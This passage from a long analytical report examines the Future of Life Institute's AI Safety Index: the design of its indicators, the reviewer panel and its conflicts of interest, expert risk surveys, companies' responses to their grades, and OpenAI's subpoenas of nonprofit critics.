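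The standard for an A in Information Sharing includes a political position. The company must disclose detailed information, cooperate fully with outside evaluators, and be one that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". The description of a C includes neutral positions on safety regulation. A company that publishes everything about its models but never comments on legislation would therefore belong near the top of the scale for disclosure but in the middle for lobbying. The domain's full name, Information Sharing and Public Messaging, covers both, but FLI's summary table shortens it to Information Sharing, so a reader of that table would reasonably assume that the grade is about openness.

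### Four indicators close to FLI's own positions

Four of the ten indicators in this domain resemble FLI's own activities and beliefs more closely than anything else in the index.

The clearest case is the indicator for whether a company endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. This wasn't one of the two indicators added in Summer 2026, so it must date from the previous edition in December 2025. FLI had therefore turned its own petition into a measure of company safety within about ten weeks of launching it. FLI told reviewers that the statement was an open letter backed by a broad coalition and that endorsing it publicly commits signatories to restraint. It didn't mention on the indicator's sheet that it had organized the statement, although an entry about Z.ai several pages later includes the phrase "the FLI's superintelligence statement". Well-informed reviewers would have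 known of FLI's role anyway.

The indicator mostly measures agreement with FLI. Signing a call for a general prohibition doesn't oblige a company to stop anything before the prohibition takes effect. A chief executive could sign sincerely and still approve a larger training run, on the grounds that only a ban covering everyone would work.

Another indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey. FLI reports who responded but doesn't tell reviewers why responding matters. Responding shows openness, because FLI publishes the answers, but it is openness toward one particular organization. The survey probably affects scores more in other domains. When FLI's staff rated the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies, they gave zero points wherever they had no information. Google DeepMind and Meta have no full public policy and supplied details through the survey. A company that ignores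 the survey can therefore miss the credit for responding and also lose points on whistleblowing, even if its internal policy is excellent.

The table shows how the companies did on these two indicators.

| Company | Who signed FLI's statement | Answered the survey | Information Sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 staff, no leaders | Yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | 4 staff, no leaders | Yes | B- |
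| Google DeepMind | 5 staff, no leaders | Yes | B- |
| Meta | Nobody | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Chief executive | Yes | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nobody | No | D |
| xAI | Nobody | No | D |
| DeepSeek | Nobody | No | D- |
| Mistral | Nobody | No | D- |

Z.ai did more to please FLI than any other company, and it got the same letter grade as two companies that did neither thing. Agreeing with FLI evidently doesn't earn a company a good grade, but it might still move it up a place in the ranking. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, each would make up 1/60 of the overall score. Raising one indicator by a full letter for the chief executive's signature would then add about 0.02 points, and Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

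Policy engagement is harder to classify. FLI records what each company and its trade associations said about particular bills, and where political money went. Reviewers read that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI guardrails, and that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped start one that opposes "burdensome regulation". FLI told the reviewers that such patterns can show which firms are willing to raise the bar for "sensible protections".

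A company that lobbies against a law requiring safety tests may well be reluctant to run them, but a company can also oppose a bill because it is badly written. FLI's sheet records companies' objections, such as the fear of conflicting state rules, but doesn't assess their merit. The indicator therefore measures support for regulation more than safety practice. Many legislators and researchers also support regulation, so the indicator doesn't measure agreement with FLI in the narrow sense that applies to the petition.

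The fourth indicator assesses how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks, and whether they do so on the basis of evidence. FLI reasons that the public needs to hear from AI companies because they know more than anyone else about what their systems can do. This is a good argument for leaders who are worried, but not for a leader who has looked at the evidence and sincerely concluded that the danger is small, because such a leader can be completely open and still score badly. Mensch may be mistaken, but he has stated his view openly, calling warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". FLI's summary of the domain describes Mistral as the company most dismissive of frontier risk.

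The indicator also gives companies credit for warning about extreme risks. Dario Amodei puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and FLI's sheet describes Anthropic's leaders as historically among the most consistent at communicating extreme risks. But in November, Tegmark, FLI's chair, cited the same kind of warnings as evidence of hypocrisy, saying that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces".

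### FLI's case for its choices

FLI has a reasonable answer to much of this. It says that existential risk is pressing, citing a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and that someone should measure whether companies are ready for it. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so the index is asking them for plans to address a danger they have acknowledged. An index that covered only what the law already requires would also be of limited use, since regulators can check that themselves.

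The gap in existing rules is a little smaller than FLI suggests. California's SB 53, which FLI summarizes for reviewers, makes a loss of control that causes death or injury a reportable incident. A Chinese government framework, included in the same summaries, covers loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival. But neither seems to require a company to publish a plan for controlling a superhuman system, and FLI is entitled to think someone should ask for one. Asking for one is still a policy choice, and people who think the risk is remote will object to giving it a sixth of the score.

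FLI can also point out that reviewers weight the indicators themselves, so anyone who thinks the petition is irrelevant can ignore it. The reviewers' comments that FLI published suggest that some did. The comments on Information Sharing cover published instructions for models, lobbying, and gaps between what leaders say and what companies do, and none mentions the petition or the survey. So the two indicators most specific to FLI probably counted for little, while the ones about regulation and risk counted for more. However, reviewers can't reweight the domains, so whatever grades they give for Existential Safety, its share of the overall score stays the same.

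A further defence is that most of the index follows laws, or codes that companies have signed. This is broadly right about the index as a whole, but not about the indicators likely to concern critics most. FLI lists matching provisions in the European Union's code of practice and in American state laws for many of its indicators, including much of risk assessment and safety frameworks. In Information Sharing, six of the ten indicators either match such a provision or record participation in a scheme that governments set up. The other four are the ones discussed above. FLI lists no matching law or code for any of the four Existential Safety indicators either.

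### First in July, condemned in November

Anthropic's first place seems to be strong evidence that FLI didn't rig its index to help its campaign, since an organization that did so would be unlikely to put the company it most wants to condemn at the top. FLI's announcement in November doesn't mention the ranking, perhaps because it was awkward.

But the order of events weakens this argument. The reviewers received their evidence on June 3, more than five months before the condemnation. In its case against Anthropic, FLI also cites material from the autumn, including a METR report on how much Anthropic's AI had sped up its research, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, and a leaked draft bill. FLI may simply have become angrier as it learned more. Other charges predated the review, however. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause on its own if safety measures fell behind,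 and reviewers criticized it severely for this but still gave it the best grade for its safety framework.

Anthropic's first place is also compatible with the claim that it isn't safe. The ranking is relative, so some company has to come first, and a C+ overall with a D+ in Existential Safety is a poor result. Someone could consistently accept every grade in the index and sign the November statement.

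The index is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's stronger claim that Anthropic is the guiltiest company of all, probably because it mainly measures precautions, while he was talking about speed. None of the 37 indicators measures how hard a company is pushing toward more powerful systems or how far it has automated its own research. If FLI had designed the index purely around its campaign, it would surely have included such an indicator. Its absence is probably better evidence of independence than the ranking is.

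The ranking rules out the crude bias of FLI arranging the order to suit its current target, but not criteria that favour companies whose leaders share FLI's beliefs about risk and regulation. Such criteria would probably favour Anthropic, so its first place is as consistent with this subtler bias as with Anthropic taking more precautions than its competitors.

The next edition should be more informative, because reviewers will be grading Anthropic for the first time since FLI's leaders publicly condemned it. If the grade falls, readers can check whether the published reasons refer to things Anthropic did after June 3. If the new edition adds an indicator for recursive self-improvement, FLI will need to explain why it did so just after making the subject its main complaint against Anthropic, the top-ranked company.

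## Do the reviewers come from one community?

FLI changes its panel slowly, so the next edition will probably include several past reviewers. Eleven people have served on its four panels, and four of them have served on every one.

### Eleven people on four panels

| Reviewer | Dec. 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
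| Tegan Maharaj, HEC Montréal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur, Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jessica Newman, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharon Li, University of Wisconsin-Madison | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng, Renmin University of China | No | No | Yes | Yes |
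| Robert Trager, University of Oxford | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | No | No | No |

Four people have reviewed all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, filling 16 of the 28 reviewer places. Five of the six reviewers in the Summer 2025 edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), had served before. All six returned for *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where Li and Zeng joined them. Trager was the only newcomer in Summer 2026.

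A stable panel makes editions easier to compare, since a company's grade is less likely to change just because different people assigned it. But a reviewer who grades severely in one edition will probably do so in the others, so low grades from a stable panel in four editions are weaker evidence than low grades from four unconnected panels.

The share of reviewers working at universities in Montreal or Berkeley has fallen, from five of seven in 2024 to four of six in Summer 2025, four of eight that winter, and three of seven in 2026. Krueger and Maharaj are both still affiliated with Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

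FLI says the reviewers for the first three editions were volunteers, so they had no fee to lose by disagreeing with FLI. But people who volunteer to grade AI companies on safety probably care about the subject more than most of their colleagues do.

### Who sat on the 2026 panel

| Reviewer | Country | Field | Policy or advocacy role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Canada | Machine learning, AI alignment | Founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk |
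| Li | United States | Reliability of machine learning | None in FLI's biography |
| Maharaj | Canada | Ecological risk, responsible AI | None in FLI's biography |
| Revanur | United States | AI policy | Founder and president of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group |
| Russell | United States | Computer science | Helped create an international AI safety association |
| Trager | United Kingdom | International governance of AI | Advises government and industry leaders |
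| Zeng | China | AI, ethics and governance | Directs a Beijing institute on AI safety; advises UN bodies |

Krueger was also a founding research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, and he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published. Russell is also on the advisory board of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which describes its work as AI policy advocacy in the public interest (*Board of Advisors*).

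The July 2026 Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the panel as several prominent researchers and advocates who "share significant concerns about advanced AI". It named Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. The description fits all three, though their concerns differ slightly.

Krueger has worried about catastrophe for his whole career. He writes in his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk. When the 2026 grades came out, he called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

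Russell's main worry is losing control of AI. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Stuart Russell*, he describes the problem as retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than people. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he says nuclear reactors must meet. Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, quotes his doubt that anyone could give quantitative guarantees for current kinds of AI systems.

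Together these views would make an A in Existential Safety impossible for any company that builds AI in the usual way. FLI already asks for quantitative safeguards in its grading scale, which makes an A very unlikely, so Russell's standard may have little effect on who gets one. It could matter more for lower grades, when a reviewer has to decide whether a serious but unproven research program deserves a C or an F.

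Maharaj's public comments have been about harm that chatbots are already doing. Cumming quotes her on digital surveillance, chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, and psychosis in long-term users. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched could still share all of these concerns.

The reviewers' anonymous comments also show more disagreement with the AI safety field than you would expect if they all came from one community. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, one reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A reviewer also objected to making alignment the main strategy, arguing that some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots, came from models that did what users wanted too readily. Many safety researchers,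 including many at Anthropic, have built their careers on these two approaches.

### Ties to FLI

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed none of the seven reviewers as directors or staff on its *Our people* page. But FLI has given money to organizations connected to two of them.

The first is Encode, Revanur's group. FLI recommended $250,000 in general support for it (Future of Life Institute, *Encode*, 2025) and lists the grant among its *2024 Grants*. Revanur joined the review panel the same year. A group can spend general support as it likes, including on its president's salary.

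The larger grants went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell chaired the steering committee that created it, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian network affiliated with the association. FLI reported a grant of $1.85 million in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and another of $1.95 million in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), for a total of $3.8 million. FLI published the second on July 17, 2026, the month the latest index came out, but it is probably the grant to the association listed in FLI's *2025 Grants*. FLI says its annual lists include only some of its grants, so there may be others.

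Russell's connection to FLI is the closest on the panel. He used to sit on its scientific advisory board, and he signed its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. If he graded Information Sharing, he was judging companies partly on whether they had endorsed a petition he had signed.

Other connections are looser. Four of the seven reviewers, Krueger, Li, Maharaj and Russell, had joined a group organized by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A 2024 copy of FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community* lists them as faculty members, along with Tegmark, FLI's chair. But it also lists Samuel Bowman, who works at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who works at Google DeepMind. Membership shows that someone takes the risk seriously, as many people at the graded companies do.

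These ties don't give a reviewer an obvious reason to prefer one company to another. In the four editions so far, the natural way for a reviewer to please FLI would have been severity, meaning harsh grades for everybody, because low grades support FLI's case for regulation. FLI's leaders first condemned Anthropic by name in November 2026, four months after the latest grades came out, so in the next edition a reviewer with the same motive would also have a reason to mark Anthropic down in particular. The ties still count as conflicts of interest, although there is no evidence that Revanur or Russell has ever graded with FLI's wishes in mind, and both had strong opinions about AI long before these grants.

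### Ties to the graded companies

The most serious tie between a 2026 reviewer and a company is Russell's paid testimony for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk founded and owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and the index grades both companies. His lawyers called Russell as an expert witness in the spring at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Russell testified on May 4, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). About a month later, on June 3, FLI sent him and the other reviewers the evidence for the index.

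In Russell's defence, an expert witness is supposed to help the court, whoever is paying. His testimony covered the dangers of AI and of a winner-take-all race. He has warned about these for years, and such a race includes xAI. The results also don't look like a favour to Musk, since xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with an F overall, while OpenAI stayed second. But FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check how Russell graded either company, or whether he graded them at all in a given domain.

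METR's test for its own staff is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. In Russell's case many people would, at least for the comparison between OpenAI and xAI. FLI could have dealt with most of the problem by adding the trial to his published biography, which includes his honours and his textbook, or by leaving those two companies to the other reviewers.

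Several other ties are weaker:

- Krueger's research at the University of Cambridge, his previous employer, received $250,000 over four years on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Good Ventures, has held a large stake in Anthropic. The money went through the university, and it isn't much for four years of research.
- Trager advises industry leaders, according to FLI's biography, which doesn't say whether any of them run graded companies.
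- Revanur graded OpenAI even though it had subpoenaed her group.
- Kasirzadeh, on the 2024 panel, had been a visiting faculty researcher at Google. FLI did mention this in her biography.

Zeng's position is unusual because his ties are to a government. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists him as China's nominee. Three of the graded companies are Chinese, and FLI writes that their ratings largely reflect China's regulations, since none has published a safety framework of its own. Anyone who grades them is therefore partly grading Chinese policy, on which Zeng is a semi-official voice. He also probably knows that policy far better than the other reviewers do. All three companies got poor grades, so there is little sign of leniency.

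The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that it selected the panel for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't define the phrase. In the first edition, FLI explained that it had looked to academia rather than industry to reduce potential conflicts, so the phrase seems to mean that reviewers shouldn't work for the companies they grade. The 2026 panel meets that standard, but at least two of its seven reviewers have something to declare under the wider standard, which includes past fees, work for a competitor's owner and grants from FLI.

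FLI's account of the panel and its methods includes no declarations from reviewers, although FLI asks companies for similar details about their outside testers. Everything above comes from grant lists, press reports and biographies, and almost none of it appears in the index.

### How typical are the panel's views?

Whether the reviewers are unusually worried depends on whom they're compared with. Krueger, Russell and Li all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of the three companies at the top of the index signed it too, so signing it doesn't distinguish the reviewers from the leaders of the companies they grade.

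Surveys give a better idea of the range. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The means were between 14% and 19% because a minority gave very high numbers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

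Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, rate the risk from AI much lower than AI experts do. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, ran a tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much.

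Nobody has published the seven reviewers' own estimates, so the panel's exact position is unknown. A panel that includes Krueger and Russell is presumably more worried than the median AI researcher and far more worried than the median superforecaster. The tournament took place in 2022 and the survey in 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that opinions may have changed a lot.

The gap in probabilities may affect the grades less than it seems to. A 0.38% chance spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year. That is roughly 5,000 times the limit Russell wants, and his limit covers any loss of control, not only extinction. A typical superforecaster who accepted his standard would also have to fail every company. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about how much risk a company may impose on everyone else, which neither survey asked about.

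### Who is missing?

No prominent critic of the idea of catastrophic AI risk has served on any of the four panels. The obvious candidate would be Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. But he spent more than a decade at Meta, one of the graded companies. Some of the best-known sceptics have worked in industry, so a rule against industry ties can unintentionally exclude them.

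The same rule excludes people who have recently built or secured a frontier model. This is a loss for a panel that has to judge whether a company's internal controls would work. An academic can tell that a plan is vague, but an engineer who has run such a system would be more likely to notice that a precise plan would fail during a busy release week.

The panel includes some specialists in present-day harms, but too few. Revanur's group works on algorithmic bias, and Maharaj speaks publicly about surveillance and psychosis. One reviewer complained that the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", which suggests that they wanted more attention to the subject. The panel has no privacy lawyer, child-safety researcher or clinician, although reviewers had to weigh lawsuits over suicides and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

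Six of the seven reviewers work in the United States, Canada or Britain, although FLI says the panel has "broad geographic diversity". None is based in the European Union, the home of Mistral, which came last.

A broader panel is possible. The United Nations has assembled a 40-member scientific panel on AI from all five of its regions, and its *Panel Members* mentions backgrounds in academia, the private sector, government and civil society. The comparison is imperfect because the UN panel reports on AI in general and doesn't have to grade its members' employers.

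### Does a shared view make the grades biased?

Critics often conclude from the panel's opinions alone that its grades are biased. The usual reply is that the reviewers are worried because they know the subject. If nearly all structural engineers think a bridge is unsafe, nobody demands a more balanced set of engineers.

This reply is only partly convincing. By his own account, Krueger became an expert because he was already worried. If many people enter AI safety research that way, the field will consist mostly of worried people regardless of the evidence, much as most theologians are believers. The tournament results also count against a simple link between knowledge and concern, because superforecasters, who are good at judging probabilities but usually know less about AI, were less worried than the experts. Either the experts know something the forecasters don't, or the forecasters are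 correcting for an error specialists tend to make about their own subject.

Giving both groups the same evidence doesn't resolve their disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts in the area, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, but neither changed its estimate much. FLI's grading sheets would probably not narrow the gap any further.

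A panel of sceptics would not be neutral either, because its members would bring their own prior views. A reviewer who is sure that superhuman AI is decades away might approve a weak plan for controlling it with little scrutiny.

Suppose that all seven reviewers grade Existential Safety, and that FLI replaces one of them with a sceptic who grades every company two full letters higher in that domain but agrees with the departing reviewer about everything else. Each company's overall score would rise by 2/42, or just under 0.05 points, and the order wouldn't change. But the top two companies are both just below a grade boundary, so Anthropic's headline grade would go from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI's from a C to a C+.

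The best evidence on whether closeness to a subject helps or harms a reviewer comes from medical grant review. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li, an economist at MIT (not the Sharon Li on FLI's panel), studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Favourable treatment alone wouldn't prove bias, since reviewers may cite good scientists more often. So she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on a committee but different numbers of permanent members among them, because permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. She measured the quality of each proposal, including rejected ones, by the publications and citations that followed.

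Li found that close reviewers were both biased and better informed. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2%, whatever the quality of the proposal. But committees with such members also gave scores that tracked quality about 30% more closely. She estimated that the expertise slightly outweighed the bias, so that keeping close reviewers out of the decisions would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%.

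Li's result is a good reason not to fill an AI safety panel with people who have never worked on AI safety. It also suggests a bias that FLI's critics rarely mention. Her reviewers were too kind to work that resembled their own, so safety researchers might be too kind to companies that do a lot of safety research. FLI writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in Existential Safety only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. Several of FLI's reviewers are outside researchers in that field. Such a bias would favour the leading companies, especially Anthropic.

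The comparison is limited because Li could check her reviewers' judgments against what the applicants later published, and no similar record exists for plans to control systems that don't exist yet. Her reviewers also differed in how close they were to each applicant, which let her separate knowledge from bias. FLI's reviewers probably differ in similar ways, but no one could repeat her analysis unless their individual grades were public.

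## How have the companies responded to their grades and to the graders?

AI companies have said little in public about their grades, even though they know far more about their own safety practices than outside reviewers do and should be the first to notice an unfair grade. OpenAI did look for hidden interests behind FLI and other nonprofits, but in a lawsuit unrelated to the index.

### Statements to the press

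Reuters asked the eight companies in the Winter 2025 edition for comment, as Kachwala reported in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company shares its safety frameworks and research and tests its models "rigorously". xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message. Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't respond.

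In these replies, no company disputes a grade or accuses FLI of bias. The statements from Google DeepMind and OpenAI are general enough to fit almost any news story about AI safety. xAI complained about journalists, and if its message was automatic, perhaps nobody at the company saw the question.

The companies could easily have quoted Tegmark to accuse FLI of using the index to campaign while posing as a neutral examiner. He told Reuters that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and kept lobbying against binding safety standards. In the release accompanying the July 2026 grades, he said they were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios.

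A company that stays silent may accept its grade, consider the index unimportant, or want to avoid more coverage. The three leaders also have little reason to attack a ranking that puts them ahead of their competitors. Those three and xAI would find it awkward to call the reviewers alarmist, because their chief executives all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, as Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.

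### Mistral's objection

Mistral made the most specific public objection after it came last in July 2026. It told AFP that FLI's framework didn't suit the way it develops models, and it told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open-source efforts. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can modify the models and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

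This complaint about method is partly right. One FLI indicator covers whether a company stops fine-tuning (further training, often by a customer) from disabling a model's safety features. A company that lets anyone download its model can do little to prevent this. In the first edition, reviewers also criticized Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced models, because people could then remove the safeguards and misuse the models.

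But the fine-tuning indicator is only one of nine in Current Harms, and Mistral got an F in five of the six domains. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish open models, and both got a C- in Current Harms. With the same grade there, Mistral would have overtaken DeepSeek but still got an F overall. Even an A there would have raised its overall grade only to a D-. FLI's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework and explain its governance, which a developer of open models can do as easily as any other developer.

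Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led FLI's evidence-gathering, cautioned Krishan against reading the ranking as a contest between closed and open models. They pointed out that xAI, a closed American developer, ranked next to DeepSeek, an open Chinese one. Tegmark said he wouldn't speculate on whether the top-ranked companies did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been in the field longest.

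Mistral's argument about closed doors is stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the concentration of power among the real harms that benchmarks fail to capture. Mistral therefore loses marks for a danger of open models but gets no credit for the main benefit it claims for them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has raised similar objections to its own index. Its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warns that the index scores norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. Both Chinese companies graded in that edition failed. FLI now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain. For the first edition, FLI considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with much smaller staffs or much weaker models,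 which would not have changed the ranking, but dropped the idea for simplicity.

### Answering the survey, or not

Companies can also respond by answering FLI's survey. Doing so takes staff time and gives FLI more evidence, so a company that considered the index a sham would presumably not answer.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
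| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Winter 2025 | Five of eight companies, including xAI | Three of eight |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

The first survey had 85 questions, compared with 35 in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), OpenAI "decided not to support this project", while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only referred FLI to material they had already published. FLI lowered the Transparency and Communication grade by one step for companies that didn't engage. A step is usually worth 0.3 points, so this lowered a company's overall score by about 0.05 points. The closest two companies in that edition were 0.10 points apart, so the penalty probably didn't affect the order.

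OpenAI had changed its mind by the following summer, and its response appeared with those of xAI and Zhipu on the survey page of the Future of Life Institute (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered that winter. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that more than half now took part. "It shows that they care," he said. He is right about the long-term trend, although the share taking part fell from 63% in the winter to 56% in the summer. Companies also have a selfish reason to answer, because they can lose marks if they don't.

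Answering FLI's questions isn't necessarily a sign of care either. In 2024, FLI asked xAI whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release highly capable models, and the respondent wrote, "Not E's style", presumably referring to Elon Musk. Asked about an internal audit team, the respondent wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". xAI reported having no cybersecurity experts for its frontier AI work and no safety team yet, though interviews were starting. These answers are alarming but admirably frank. xAI got a C for Transparency and Communication, which was the joint highest mark in that domain and above Anthropic's D+.

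xAI answered the first three surveys but not the fourth, and FLI gives no reason for the change. Its silence may have contributed to its fall in the ranking, since FLI faulted it for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team and the survey has a section on safety teams. FLI acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. A reader who sees xAI's F can't tell them apart either.

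### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, trying to find out whether competitors were secretly funding them. The subpoenas were part of a court case in which Musk, who owns xAI, had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. At least seven nonprofits said they had received one. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names six: FLI, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The Midas Project, which had questioned the restructuring in an open letter, also received one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

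Encode's case is the best documented. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was campaigning for SB 53, California's bill on transparency and whistleblowing at large AI companies.

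The text of the nine requests is public because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted it. A blogger who is a fierce critic of the company, thezvi, reprinted it in *OpenAI #15*. Five of the requests concerned Musk:

- any part he had played in founding Encode;
- any coordination with him over Encode's activities concerning OpenAI;
- any communications with him about OpenAI;
- any money from him;
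- any role he had in an open letter to OpenAI.

The second and third of these also named FLI, Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into a takeover bid for OpenAI. A sixth request covered takeover bids.

The remaining three went much further. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates. It also asked for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, whether or not they involved Musk.

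#### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing The Midas Project, which he said had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. On SB 53, he said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had never opposed the bill.

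OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. One of OpenAI's leads was weak. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which suggested a link to Musk's car company. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's former name.

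#### What the nonprofits answered

Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and that he would have more readily believed a request was made in good faith if it had been limited to Musk and funders. Encode refused to hand over private communications and objected in writing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". He said OpenAI instead subpoenaed a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

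Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most careful case against the subpoenas. Encode wasn't a party to the lawsuit but had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, as nonprofits often do, which disclosed who had paid for it. Three of the other groups, Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, hadn't filed anything in Musk's case. The groups Page looked at had all campaigned against the restructuring, and all had publicly criticized Musk as well. Page had worked with several of them, so he isn't neutral, but readers can check most of these points.

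Critics included Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, in which case the requests were broad more from carelessness than from a plan to intimidate.

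#### What came of it

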